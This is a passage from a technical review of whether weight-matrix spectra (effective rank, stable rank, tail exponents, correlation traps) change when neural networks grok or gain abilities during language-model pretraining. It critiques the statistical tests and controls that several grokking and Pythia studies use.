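The results in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* show why the swap matters in practice. One of its signals is the size of QK − KQ, where Q and K are the query and key matrices. This measures how much the order of multiplication matters. It isn't a summary of either matrix's singular values, but it comes from the weights alone and raises the same question about timing. The preprint, by a single author, reports when this quantity peaked in six runs:

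| Task | Step of the peak in each run | Step at which each run generalized |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 600, 600, 600 | 600, 1,400, 1,000 |
| Commands to actions | 1,500, 1,500, 1,500 | 3,000, 4,000, 2,500 |

The preprint describes the peak as a precursor with "100% reliability" because it never came after generalization. But that remains true however the generalization times are swapped among runs of the same task. There are 6 possible assignments per task, or 36 for the two tasks together, and the average lead is the same in all of them. These numbers therefore don't connect the peak to a particular run's gain, and a peak that always came at a fixed step would produce the same table.

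The weight snapshots were 200 to 500 steps apart, so small differences in the peak's timing between seeds could have gone unnoticed. But the timing of generalization varied between seeds by 800 steps on one task and 1,500 on the other, so a peak that closely tracked generalization would have moved by more than the gap between snapshots. The comparison runs never generalized, but they also had no weight decay, so they don't show whether the peak is tied to generalization.

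### Fast runs and slow runs

The seed-swap test rules out changes that come at the same step in every run, but not changes that follow each run's own pace. A run with a late onset may be slower at everything, perhaps just because of unlucky starting weights. If the spectrum changes when a run reaches a certain stage of development, and slow runs reach both that stage and the gain late, the test will give a small p-value even though the gain didn't cause the change.

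A second landmark in each run can help. In grokking, the natural choice is the step at which the network has memorized its training data, which Mehendale and Chopra also use. We can then measure time in multiples of each run's memorization time and do the swap in those units.

In this constructed example, the spectrum always changes in a burst at 10 times the memorization step, whenever the gain comes:

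| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 200 | 400 |
| Spectral burst | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Gain | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The ordinary swap test is misleading here. Run A has a burst at its own gain date, step 2,000, but Run B has none at its own, step 6,000. With the dates exchanged, neither run has a burst. The test therefore favors the true assignment, even though the burst follows the pace of the run rather than the gain.

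On the adjusted clock, Run A gains the ability at 10 times its memorization step and Run B at 15 times. If we exchange these multiples, we check Run A at step 3,000 and Run B at step 4,000. Run B has its burst at step 4,000, so the exchanged assignment now includes one burst, the same number as the true assignment. If the bursts had instead coincided with the gains, at step 2,000 in Run A and step 6,000 in Run B, the true assignment would have included two bursts and the exchanged one none.

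The adjusted test does not match exactly on the training step, so early drift and the learning-rate schedule can interfere again. Running both tests makes sense because a change that passes only the ordinary test may reflect pace, and one that passes only the adjusted test may reflect differences in background change between steps.

The landmark also has to vary between runs. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) planned to correct its correlations for memorization time, but every run of a given task had memorized its data by the same checkpoint, so the correction had no effect. More frequent checkpoints early in training might have revealed differences. A landmark closer to the gain would vary more, but it could also be part of the gain. For instance, correcting for the step at which log-probability on test problems starts to rise would mean correcting for the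 start of the learning that the study is meant to explain.

Harris offers a way to correct for a whole series of measurements instead of one date. In a training study, X could be a run's test accuracy over time, Y its spectral measure and Z a sign of general progress, such as training loss. For runs i and j, one first removes from Yᵢ everything that a linear combination of Zᵢ and Zⱼ can explain. Calling the remainder Rᵢⱼ, one then computes

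Gᵢ = average over j of [match(Xᵢ, Rᵢⱼ) − match(Xⱼ, Rᵢⱼ)]

where "match" can be a correlation or another measure of how well one series predicts the other. If accuracy adds nothing beyond general progress, the values of G average zero across runs, and a t-test can check this as long as they are spread fairly symmetrically.

Removing both runs' Z is important. In Harris's simulation, removing only Zᵢ made the remainder look more like the other run's X than its own run's, which produced a significant result where there was no relationship. The method also removes only linear effects, and it can remove too much. If Z is the total size of the weights and the gain itself shrinks the weights, the correction removes some of the effect it was meant to reveal.

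### Runs that never gain the ability

Another remedy is to look at runs that never make the gain. If their spectra change just as much at the same stage of training, the change can happen without the gain. Fast and slow runs can both serve as controls, as long as they don't acquire the ability, so differences in pace are less of a problem.

Control runs that never gain the ability are hard to find under the same settings. At the weight decay where 29 of Mehendale and Chopra's networks generalized, only one failed to, and comparing a single onset with one control run can't give a p-value below 0.5. A run that fails may also just be very slow, and might gain the ability if training continued.

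Researchers can also train networks that can't develop the ability. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) includes networks trained on the same problems as the others but with random answers, so they have no rule to learn and should never generalize. But memorizing random answers may change the weights differently from memorizing sums, so these controls may be imperfectly matched too.

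### Hundreds of tests at once

A transformer with 12 layers might have 6 weight matrices in each, and a study could apply 5 spectral measures to every matrix, for a total of 12 × 6 × 5 = 360 tests. If the spectral changes were unrelated to the gain, an average of 360 × 0.05 = 18 tests would still have p-values below 0.05. A paper could report these false positives as evidence of which layers the ability forms in.

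The tests are not independent, because effective rank and stable rank often move together and neighboring layers develop in similar ways. The average is still 18 false positives, but they come in groups, so one study might have none and another might have 60 that seem to support each other. Agreement between several measures or adjacent layers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 360 tests, a p-value has to be at most 0.05/360, or about 0.00014. Under the rank formula, that would require at least 7,199 controls. The seed-swap test would require eight runs, because seven allow only 5,040 assignments. The stricter 1/nⁿ criterion would require six runs.

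The test count has to include every version of the analysis that could have produced the main result. Using three window lengths and two ways of dating the gain raises the count from 360 to 2,160, and the seed-swap test then needs nine runs. Searching for the time of the largest change also adds tests. A researcher who checks 20 windows around an onset and reports the best one has run 20 tests. Liang and colleagues apply the same correction when they look for an event at many time points.

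Choosing one matrix and one measure in advance avoids most of the problem, and a study can then report everything else as exploratory. But the theory gives little help with that choice because it doesn't predict which matrix a new ability will use.

The max-T method allows more measures without such a severe penalty. In a seed-swap study, it works like this:

1. Reassign the onset dates in the same way for all 360 combinations of matrix and measure.
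2. Put the 360 totals on a common scale, for example by subtracting each one's average over all assignments and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Record only the largest of the 360.
4. Repeat for every assignment, and rank the true assignment's largest value among the others.

If two measures always move together, they also do so in every assignment, so the max-T correction doesn't raise the threshold for the second one as it would for an unrelated measure. *METER* (2026) uses this correction in a test of how the brain's electrical activity jumps between brief, stable patterns. With five measures and no real effect, at least one crossed the corrected threshold in 5.4% of simulated studies, close to the intended 5%. *METER* notes that this result supports the method for the kinds of data it simulated but doesn't guarantee that the method works for others.

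With max-T, the smallest possible p-value depends only on the number of assignments, so four runs can reach 1/24 even with 360 tests. But to reach it, a real effect in one matrix has to exceed the largest of the 360 values in each of the other 23 assignments, which a modest effect is unlikely to do. A null result from four runs and 360 tests is therefore weak evidence that the gain had no effect on the spectra.

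## What the grokking experiments show

Mehendale and Chopra's addition experiment provides the most complete evidence on grokking, with 29 transformers that generalized under identical settings.

### A fall that follows the gain

The transformer has one layer. W_in, the matrix that matters most here, maps 128 numbers per token to the 512 units of the feed-forward block. The effective rank of W_in falls twice during training.

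The first fall in effective rank comes from weight decay and happens whether or not the network ever generalizes. Weight decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, which shrinks the random starting weights to about 2% of their original size after 4,000 steps. Random weights spread over all directions, so losing them lowers the effective rank to about 60% of its initial value. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measure only changes after step 4,000.

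The second fall comes around the gain, which is dated to the first recorded step with 95% test accuracy. On average, the effective rank drops fastest 905 steps after that, with a standard deviation of 506 steps. The delay is similar whether the gain comes early or late. The step of the gain and the step of the steepest fall have a correlation of 0.99, and a run that generalizes 1,000 steps later has its steepest fall about 1,020 steps later. If the fall followed memorization instead, it would come at about the same step in every run, because all 29 runs had memorized their training problems by step 250.

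They defined this measure on their first 15 seeds and then trained 15 more to check it. In the new runs, the steepest fall came an average of 850 steps after the onset. It came after the onset in 14 runs and exactly at the onset in the remaining run. Their reported p-value of 0.00001 applies only to the order of the two events, not to whether the spectrum changed more at the onset than at other times.

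However, they published both dates for each new run, which is enough for a version of the seed-swap test. In every run, the steepest fall came between 0 and 2,000 steps after that run's own onset. There are about 1.3 trillion ways to assign the 15 onset dates to the 15 runs, and only 13,248 of them, or about 1 in 100 million, put every fall in that range. They did not run this test themselves, and the 2,000-step range comes from the same data, so the true odds are less extreme. Still, neither chance nor a spectral change that always comes at a fixed step plausibly explains a match this close.

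### Comparing runs at the same step

The timing of the fall doesn't tell us how much larger it is than the ordinary change at that stage of training. For that, we need runs that had not yet generalized. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many singular directions make up 99% of the squared size of W_in at several fixed steps, which makes the comparison possible:

| Runs | Step 5,000 | Step 10,000 | Change |
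|---|---|---|---|
| 12 that generalized by step 10,000 | about 73.5 | 42.8 | −31 |
| 17 that generalized later | about 73.5 | 77.2 | +4 |
| 1 that never generalized | 75 | 84 | +9 |

The figure of 73.5 is the average over all 29 successful runs, which varied so little at step 5,000 that each group's own average must have been within about 5 of it. So over the same 5,000 steps, with the same settings, the spectrum changed several times as much in the runs that made the gain. The contrast was similar for the unembedding matrix, which turns the network's final internal state into scores for the possible answers. Its count fell from about 65 to 35 in the runs that had generalized, but only to 60 in those that had not.

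This is the clearest time-matched evidence in the grokking work that a spectrum can change more at a capability gain than at other times. It applies to one small network on one task, and the size of the difference depends on the matrix. In the embedding matrix, which turns each number into a vector, the count at step 10,000 was 39 in the runs that had generalized and 48 in those that had not.

The contrast between the 60% fall in the successful runs and the 15–23% fall in the seven runs that never generalized is weaker than it looks. Three of those seven had a tenth of the usual weight decay, so about 67% of their random starting weights remained at step 4,000. Their later falls of 22–23% therefore probably include much of the first fall, which the successful runs had already completed.

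In the only unsuccessful run with the same weight decay as the successful runs, effective rank fell by 15%. At its steepest, it dropped by 4.0 per 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 10.4 in the successful runs. This run is the best-matched control and shows the biggest contrast, but it is only one run.

The runs can't rule out a difference in general pace because memorization can't serve as the second landmark. All of them had memorized the training problems by the first recorded checkpoint.

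### What disappears when the rank falls

To find out what the network loses when its rank falls, Mehendale and Chopra also cut each matrix down to its strongest directions and counted how many they had to keep for the network's outputs to stay within 10% of their original values. Unlike effective rank, this count measures how many directions the network uses. The network needed 27–53 directions per matrix three thousand steps before the onset and 11–17 at the onset.

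The timing suggests that the missing directions had stored memorized answers. A transformer that has learned modular addition represents numbers as waves with a few specific frequencies, as Nanda and colleagues found in 2023. One can therefore split its output into those frequencies and everything else. If the training loss is low with only those frequencies, the general solution is in place. If it is high without them, the network no longer has memorized answers to fall back on. On average, the events came in this order:

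| Event | Steps relative to the onset |
|---|---|
| Loss with only the solution's frequencies is halfway down | −1,966 |
| Effective rank of W_in starts its second fall | −1,888 |
| Loss without those frequencies is halfway up | −1,026 |
| Number of W_in directions the outputs need is halfway down | −862 |
| Test accuracy reaches 95% | 0 |
| Effective rank of W_in falls fastest | +905 |

The network forms the general solution first, then loses the memorized answers, and its spectrum changes most after both. Weight decay could explain the delay. Once the loss no longer maintains a weight, weight decay halves it only every 693 steps, so a direction can keep shrinking for well over a thousand steps after the network stops using it. If so, the delay should be longer with weaker weight decay. The existing runs can't test this because none with weaker weight decay generalized.

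If the spectral change is mostly this kind of cleanup, its size depends on how much of the matrix was unused and how quickly weight decay removes the unused part. It would be a poor measure of how much the network had learned, because a network trained with little weight decay could make the same gain and keep the unused directions.

The table also shows that the fall precedes the gain only if "the gain" means the last part of the rise in accuracy. The fall starts when accuracy averages 34%, about 1,900 steps before accuracy reaches 95%. But in 28 of the 29 runs, it starts at or after the first step with 10% accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra reasonably conclude that the fall is part of the transition.

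### A network that generalizes with almost no change in rank

The same researchers trained a second network on the same addition problem, and its effective rank barely changed at the gain. This network has one hidden layer of 128 units that square their inputs, and no attention. It was trained with a different loss and much weaker weight decay. All 15 runs generalized close to step 12,600. Between steps 10,000 and 12,500, average test accuracy rose from 37% to 96%, while the effective rank of the first matrix rose 0.2%, from 115.7 to 115.9.

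The effective rank fell later, first dropping 1% below its peak about 6,400 steps after the onset and reaching 104 by step 100,000. The same order held in all 30 runs on two further tasks, multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. A study that measured effective rank only in a short window around the onset would have found almost no change.

The matrix still changed during the gain, but mainly in its directions. Mehendale and Chopra compared the matrix's 89 strongest output directions at each stage with those at the end of training, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and random directions score 0.773.

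| Window | Rise in overlap with the final directions | Change in effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 5,000–10,000 | 0.025 | under 1% |
| Steps 10,000–15,000, containing the gain | 0.068 | under 1% |
| Steps 15,000–20,000 | 0.050 | about 1% |

The singular vectors moved toward their final directions fastest in the window with the gain, which fits the earlier theoretical point that a matrix can acquire a new function by turning them. However, these windows come from different stages of training, and the 15 onsets are too close together to provide time-matched controls. Effective rank also misses some changes in the singular values. For example, the stable rank of the same matrix peaked around the onset and then started to fall.

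### A late fall caused by the optimizer

The second network's late fall in effective rank turned out to depend on a small constant in its optimizer. Adam-type optimizers divide each weight's average recent gradient, m, by a measure of how large its gradients have typically been, √v. They add a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero:

step size = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

By step 20,000, the network had solved the task and its gradients were so small that √v was below ε for 87% of the weights. By step 100,000, √v was below ε for nearly all of them. The formula then reduces to learning rate × m / ε. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an ε of 10⁻⁸, this is gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 100,000.

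To confirm this, Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different values of ε:

| ε | Effective rank at step 20,000 | Effective rank at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 115.1 | 117.8 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 115.1 | 114.8 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 115.1 | 104.8 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 115.1 | 94.7 |

Test accuracy stayed at 100% in every case, but the effective rank rose by 2% or fell by 18%, depending on a constant that few researchers would think to report. Gradient descent with momentum and the same effective learning rate reproduced the fall, with a final effective rank of 103.8.

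This also weakens one of their comparisons. They trained five of these networks on random answers, and the effective rank fell by only 1.1%, compared with 10.5% in the networks that generalized. But the random-answer networks still got about 16% of their training problems wrong at the end, so their gradients may never have become small enough for ε to dominate. In that case, their spectra would have changed little for reasons unrelated to generalization.

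### Forcing the rank down

If a falling rank caused grokking, a network that started with a low rank should generalize sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a matrix as a product, W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, which caps the rank of W at r. Writing a matrix this way also changes how it trains, even when r is too large to limit the rank. Each capped network should therefore be compared with one that uses the same product but has no effective cap, which for W_in means r = 128.

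| W_in in the transformer | Runs that generalized | Average onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| Product with no cap | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Rank at most 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Rank at most 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Rank at most 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Rank at most 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |

The finished solution needs only about 13 directions of W_in, so caps of 16 or more still allow it. None of these caps made the network generalize sooner on average, and the tighter ones made generalization less reliable. Caps on the embedding matrix did more harm, stopping 15 of 20 runs from generalizing.

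In the network without attention, writing the weight matrix as a product sped up generalization, and capping the product's rank reduced that speedup. The ordinary version generalized at around step 12,500, the uncapped product at around step 1,670, and the version capped at rank 64 at around step 2,450. The uncapped product is the right control because comparing the capped version only with the ordinary one would make low rank appear to speed up generalization fivefold.

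The uncapped product also reversed the direction of the spectral change. Its effective rank fell to about 77 near step 330, climbed to 106 by the onset, and then fell to 91 by step 8,000. So on the same task, effective rank can fall, stay flat or rise as accuracy climbs, depending on how the network is built and trained. A warning system based only on falling rank would miss the flat and rising cases.

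These experiments show that low rank alone is not enough to cause the gain, but they could have missed a speedup of a few thousand steps. With five runs per setting and onsets that varied by 4,000–6,000 steps, the difference in onset between the rank-32 cap and its control has a standard error of about 3,000 steps, assuming the runs are independent.

The grokking experiments do not show whether the transformer could generalize if its rank were kept high. The network without attention fairly clearly could, since with stronger weight decay its effective rank fell by only 0.5% after the gain and it still reached 100% accuracy.

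### Whether the spectrum gives a warning

A signal could be useful without causing the gain if it came early enough and rarely gave false alarms. Mehendale and Chopra tried an alarm that goes off when a measure rises more than three standard deviations above its average over an early stretch of training. One measure was the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values' shares, which rises as the spectrum concentrates in a few directions.

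For W_in, with an initial stretch of 2,500 or 5,000 steps, the alarm went off before the onset in all 14 successful runs examined, but also in all seven runs that never generalized. With an initial stretch of 10,000 steps, it went off before the onset in all nine runs whose onsets came after step 10,000, and false alarms fell to three of seven. But the typical warning was only 750 steps, and by then accuracy would usually have been rising already. The early alarms probably reflect the loss of the random starting weights, which happens in every run.

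A measure designed around the known solution did no better. It scores how closely the embedding resembles single-frequency waves, which the general solution uses to represent numbers. The score rose before the gain in nearly every successful run, but it also gave false alarms, rising in all seven unsuccessful runs.

In the network without attention, only one of the 63 tested combinations of measure, initial stretch and threshold gave an early warning in every run without a false alarm. That combination used the size of the gradient, not the weights. The paper calls this result exploratory because one success in 63 attempts could easily be luck.

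### Gaps in the updates and gaps in the weights

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) reports a sign of grokking that gives few false alarms, based on the spectrum of the weight updates rather than of the weights. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, with and without weight decay and with three seeds for each combination. At each step, Xu measured the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the 20-by-20 matrix of inner products between the last 20 updates to the attention weights.

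| Runs | Weight decay | Generalized? | Gap closed | Average shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, a² + b² | Yes | Yes | 12 of 12 | 40-fold |
| The same four operations | No | No | 0 of 12 | 1.2-fold |
| a² + ab + b², a³ + ab | Yes | No | 1 of 6 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two operations | No | No | 0 of 6 | 1.1-fold |

The gap closed in all 12 grokking runs and in 1 of 24 controls. But 18 of those controls had no weight decay, so comparing them with the grokking runs can't separate the effect of grokking from the effect of weight decay. The other six controls are the informative ones because they had weight decay and still didn't generalize, and the gap closed in one of them.

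One of six is still much lower than 12 of 12, but the six runs cover only two operations, and the 12 grokking runs cover four others. If we count operations instead of seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or about 0.07. The difference in tasks also matters because networks may produce different updates when learning a³ + ab than when learning a + b, whether or not they generalize.

The exception is also hard to interpret. Xu describes it as a late decline, at step 41,700, comparable to those in the grokking runs, which were all at least 15-fold. But a 15-fold decline in one of the six runs would alone make the group's average at least 2.5, and the reported average is 1.5, so it apparently doesn't include the full decline.

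A more basic problem is that the gap depends on the size of the updates. Each eigenvalue grows with the square of the update length, so if every update became 6.3 times shorter, the gap would shrink 40-fold even if their directions stayed the same. Updates may well get smaller once a network has solved its task. The ratio of the two eigenvalues would avoid this problem, because scaling every update equally leaves it unchanged. The reported shrinkage is also measured from early training to after the gain, so it doesn't show how much the gap changed in a short window around the onset.

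*Spectral Edge Dynamics*, an earlier preprint by Xu, makes the stronger claim that changes in the update gap came before every grokking event, in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without. That comparison divides the runs by weight decay, so it has the same weakness as the 18 uninformative controls.

Xu also moved the weights slightly along each of the leading update directions and recorded which inputs this affected most. For addition, the effect rose and fell in a wave as a + b increased. On average, the effects of the three leading directions had 29% of their power at a single frequency, compared with 18% for weaker directions and about 2% expected with no pattern. For subtraction, the figure was about 16% for both leading and weaker directions. This is moderate evidence that the leading updates are specially related to the task for addition, but there is no such evidence for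 subtraction.

Xu's results on the weights themselves differ between tasks. For modular arithmetic, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* describes two leading singular values that are almost equal before the gain and then separate. When two singular values are nearly equal, a small update can rotate their singular vectors by a large angle, and Xu proposes that grokking happens as this instability ends.

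But in the bracket and command tasks of *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, the gap was still small when the networks generalized and kept widening long afterwards. Xu concludes in that paper that the gap is a consequence of grokking, driven by continued weight decay.

In a third pattern, the query matrix of Mehendale and Chopra's transformer ended with only four significant directions in every run, including the seven that never generalized. Its final rank therefore can't be used to identify the runs that generalized. The network has four heads and gives its answer at the equals sign, which is the same in every problem, so each head needs only one query.

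All of Xu's papers discussed here are single-author preprints. Together they suggest that the updates differ in some way between networks that grok and networks that don't, but they don't establish that a weight spectrum changes more at the gain than at a matched time.

### The tail exponent, before and after the gain

In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) tracked the tail exponent α for much longer than most grokking studies run. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, starting with weights eight times their usual size. In the main runs, which had no weight decay, the network first memorized the images and then reached its best test accuracy at around a million steps. Test accuracy later fell to about 50% while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this fall anti-grokking and describe it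 as a return to chance, although chance on ten digits would be 10%.

They computed α with WeightWatcher, a program Martin wrote. According to the theory behind it, α should be close to 2 in a layer that generalizes as well as possible, and lower values indicate overfitting.

| Layer | About 100,000 steps, before the gain | About 1 million steps, best accuracy | About 10 million steps, after the collapse |
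|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The exponent α fell while the network learned to generalize, but it averaged 2.9 at peak accuracy, whereas Prakash and Martin say it approaches 2. They also say that α dropped sharply during grokking, between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, but they report that test accuracy rose quickly only after about 100,000 steps. On that timeline, the sharp drop came while the network was still memorizing.

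Whether α changed more during the gain than afterwards depends on how we measure time. It fell by 1.1 during the gain, between 100,000 and 1 million steps, and by 1.8 afterwards, between 1 million and 10 million. Per million steps, it fell by 1.2 during the gain and 0.2 afterwards. On the paper's logarithmic axis, the later change is larger. Neither comparison shows how α would have changed over the same steps without the gain.

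The exponent α behaved differently in Prakash and Martin's second experiment, which trained a small transformer on modular addition. It was close to 2 at the best accuracy, but when the network later lost its ability, α rose to about 3.1 in the layer they highlight. They explain that the power law covered the whole spectrum in this network, which makes α hard to fit. A single threshold for α would therefore mean different things in the two networks.

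### Correlation traps and the late collapse

Their main evidence for the collapse is the number of correlation traps, the outliers that remain after shuffling a matrix's entries. In the digit network without weight decay, neither layer had any before the gain or at peak accuracy. By 10 million steps, the first layer had 7.5 on average and the second had one. With mild weight decay, the first layer had two, the second had one, and accuracy fell less.

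This spectral measure changed when the network lost the ability, but not when it gained it. The measure might therefore be useful in a monitoring system, which should detect losses as well as gains. In the first layer, the strongest direction also came to resemble a particular digit, which suggests that the network had started to rely on individual training images.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, also found that traps multiplied as test accuracy fell in a GPT-2-style model that had learned to combine two facts from an artificial database into a third. When they rescaled the weights of saved checkpoints, the trap count still distinguished the collapse from the earlier phases, so it isn't simply a measure of overall weight size. They note that traps can be harmless and propose feeding random data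 through the network to see how much each trap affects its outputs.

The second preprint has the same two authors and uses the same program, so it isn't an independent check. Both preprints also lack the most important control, networks that trained for equally long and kept their accuracy. The traps appear very late in training, and the digit networks developed traps and lost accuracy both with and without weight decay. Without that control, the experiments can't show that the traps are tied to the collapse in accuracy and not just to millions of extra steps. A few weights may grow very large in any run this long, particularly without weight decay to limit them.

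### Weight norm as the rival explanation

A spectral measure is useful only if it adds information beyond simpler measures, the most obvious of which is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued in *Omnigrok* that grokking happens when a network starts with weights that are too large and weight decay slowly shrinks them to a size at which the network can generalize. In such a network, the norm would change around the time of the capability gain, and the spectrum might change only because weight decay was removing the random part of each matrix.

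The norm can't be the whole explanation. In Mehendale and Chopra's network without attention, raising weight decay from zero to 0.1 only moved the onset from step 12,700 to step 13,400. The weights also grew instead of shrinking, with the first matrix's norm rising from about 158 at random initialization to around 730 by step 20,000, after the gain. Prakash and Martin's digit network also generalized without weight decay while its norm was rising.

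In other settings, weight decay has a strong effect on the timing. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the same kind of network with cross-entropy, the loss function used for language models, stronger weight decay made the gain come much earlier:

| Weight decay | Average onset | Effective rank at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 71.1 |
| 0.03 | 4,500 | 98.7 |
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 115.7 |

The networks that generalized earliest also ended with the highest effective rank, the opposite of what one would expect if compression caused the gain. The largest spectral collapse in any of these experiments occurred at a weight decay of 0.3, where the weights shrank to almost zero, the effective rank fell to 1, and the network learned nothing.

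The 29 transformers provide a better test of whether the spectrum adds anything, because they all had the same weight decay. Every run had lost about 98% of its random starting weights by step 4,000, but the onsets came 2,500 to 17,000 steps later. The loss of the starting weights therefore can't explain why the second fall in effective rank came earlier in some runs than in others.

The norm of the learned weights could still fall at the onset, and that fall might identify the gain just as well as a fall in effective rank. Effective rank does not change when the whole matrix shrinks uniformly, but it does change when weight decay shrinks only the unused directions, which also lowers the norm. To separate the two, one could compute the change score for both measures in the same onset and control windows, then check whether effective rank still distinguishes onset windows from control windows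 after accounting for the change in norm.

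## What language-model pretraining shows

The grokking experiments include one fairly clear time-matched comparison, but there may be none for language-model pretraining. A brief preprint search in October 2026 found no study that compares the change in weight spectra when a language model gains an ability with the change at the same stage in models that don't gain it, though the search could have missed one. Researchers have tracked weight spectra through pretraining and identified when new abilities appear, often in the same public models, but apparently in separate studies.

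### How the spectra develop

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the weights of a Pythia model with random matrices at a few stages of training, from step 0 to step 143,000. Training pushed some singular values beyond the range expected for a random matrix, especially in query matrices and later layers. In block 20, the value matrix, which determines what an attention head passes on from the tokens it attends to, developed clear outliers late in training. The attention output matrix in the same block stayed closer to the random prediction. The spectra shown for this block are from steps 50,000 and 143,000, which are too far apart to link the outliers to any particular ability.

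Zhang and colleagues also compared each checkpoint with the end of training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The similarity approached 1 early for the singular values but rose gradually for the weights, which shows that the normalized spectrum settles long before the weights do.

This contrast exaggerates the difference. Singular values are never negative and are always listed in order of size, so any two spectra have a fairly high cosine similarity. The spectrum of a large square random matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a completely flat spectrum, while two unrelated weight matrices have a similarity of about 0.

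The step-to-step change in the spectrum, which fell to about 0.0001 in their smallest model, is better evidence. But a change score covers a whole window of steps, and single-step changes can add up or cancel out. A thousand changes of this size would total 0.1 if they all went in the same direction, but only about 0.003 if their directions were random. The normalized spectrum of a random 768-by-768 matrix, viewed as a vector, has a length of about 0.04, so even the smaller total would be about 7% of that length. A spectrum that has "settled" could therefore still change noticeably over 1,000 steps.

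Whether the spectrum settles also depends on the training data. In *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of attention matrices dropped sharply at the start of language training and then leveled off. Some models had first trained on artificial data. When that data consisted of formal logical derivations, stable rank kept falling throughout that first stage, in both attention and feed-forward matrices. With other artificial data, it fell only in the earliest steps. Control runs should therefore use the same kind of data as the runs that gain the ability.

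### Why early gains coincide with spectral change

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the early settling. They prove that, after some point in training, the change in the normalized spectrum at each step stays below a limit proportional to

learning rate ÷ size of the matrix

An update of a given size changes the shape of a small matrix more than that of a large one. If a matrix grows from size 1 to size 10 while its updates stay at 0.01, each update falls from 1% of the matrix's size to 0.1%. The proof covers a one-layer transformer with one attention head and assumes that the weights grow at every step, so it doesn't strictly apply to real language models. But the basic argument is plausible, and it doesn't depend on what the network is learning.

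Controls need the same settings for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues find that weight decay limits the growth of the weights and so allows the spectrum to change more. Lowering the learning rate directly reduces how much the spectrum can change.

They go further and suggest that the early spectral changes drive the fast initial fall in the loss. Their evidence is that the loss and the spectrum both start to change more slowly at about the same step in all four models. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because any two quantities that change quickly at first and slowly later would show a similar pattern.

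The same problem applies to any ability that appears in the first 1,000 steps. The window in which it appears will have a high change score, but so would the same window in a run where the ability could not form.

### The shared onset in Pythia

Induction heads in Pythia are an example of this problem. Each Pythia training step processes about 2.1 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens). The last of the closely spaced early checkpoints is at step 512, after 1.07 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint is at step 1,000, after 2.1 billion.

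*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested five sets of Pythia checkpoints from models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. All five gained induction between these two checkpoints. The induction score, which measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, rose from 0.019 to 0.93. The models' advantage on repeated random sequences rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats. Previous-token heads, which induction heads rely on, had already begun to form by step 512.

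The public checkpoints therefore provide only one window that contains the onset, and it is the same for every model. It is 488 steps long, while the window before it is 256 steps and the one after it is 1,000. The learning rate is probably still rising during this window, since Baherwani and colleagues used 1,430 warm-up steps in their own training runs, which followed the Pythia recipe. No other window in the same run matches the onset window in length, stage of training and learning rate.

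Adding seeds doesn't solve the problem if they all gain the ability in the same window. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed the starting weights and the composition of the training batches, but the runs still developed on much the same schedule. Around step 1,000, the models began to give non-random answers, and agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions peaked. If all ten seeds of a given size gain induction between steps 512 and 1,000, which seems likely, swapping windows between seeds changes nothing, so the seed-swap test gives a p-value of 1.

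Howe likewise concludes that the public checkpoints cannot be used to test the timing of induction in individual runs. They also cannot show whether weight spectra change more when induction heads form than they would have at that stage of training anyway.

### Three phases in the activations

More is known about the activation spectra of large models. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran 15,000 text sequences through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, another family of open language models. They computed the effective rank, which they call RankMe, of the final layer's activations at the last token of each sequence.

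The effective rank fell quickly while the learning rate was rising, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. While the rank was growing, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly once that match had stopped improving and the rank was shrinking. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved both while the rank was growing and while it was shrinking.

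The TriviaQA result is interesting because it involves a late gain in models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. But the final phase covers a long stretch of training, so it will include many late-appearing abilities, whether or not they are related to the shrinking rank. Li and colleagues compare the phases with accuracy curves rather than control runs, and they call their findings "primarily correlational".

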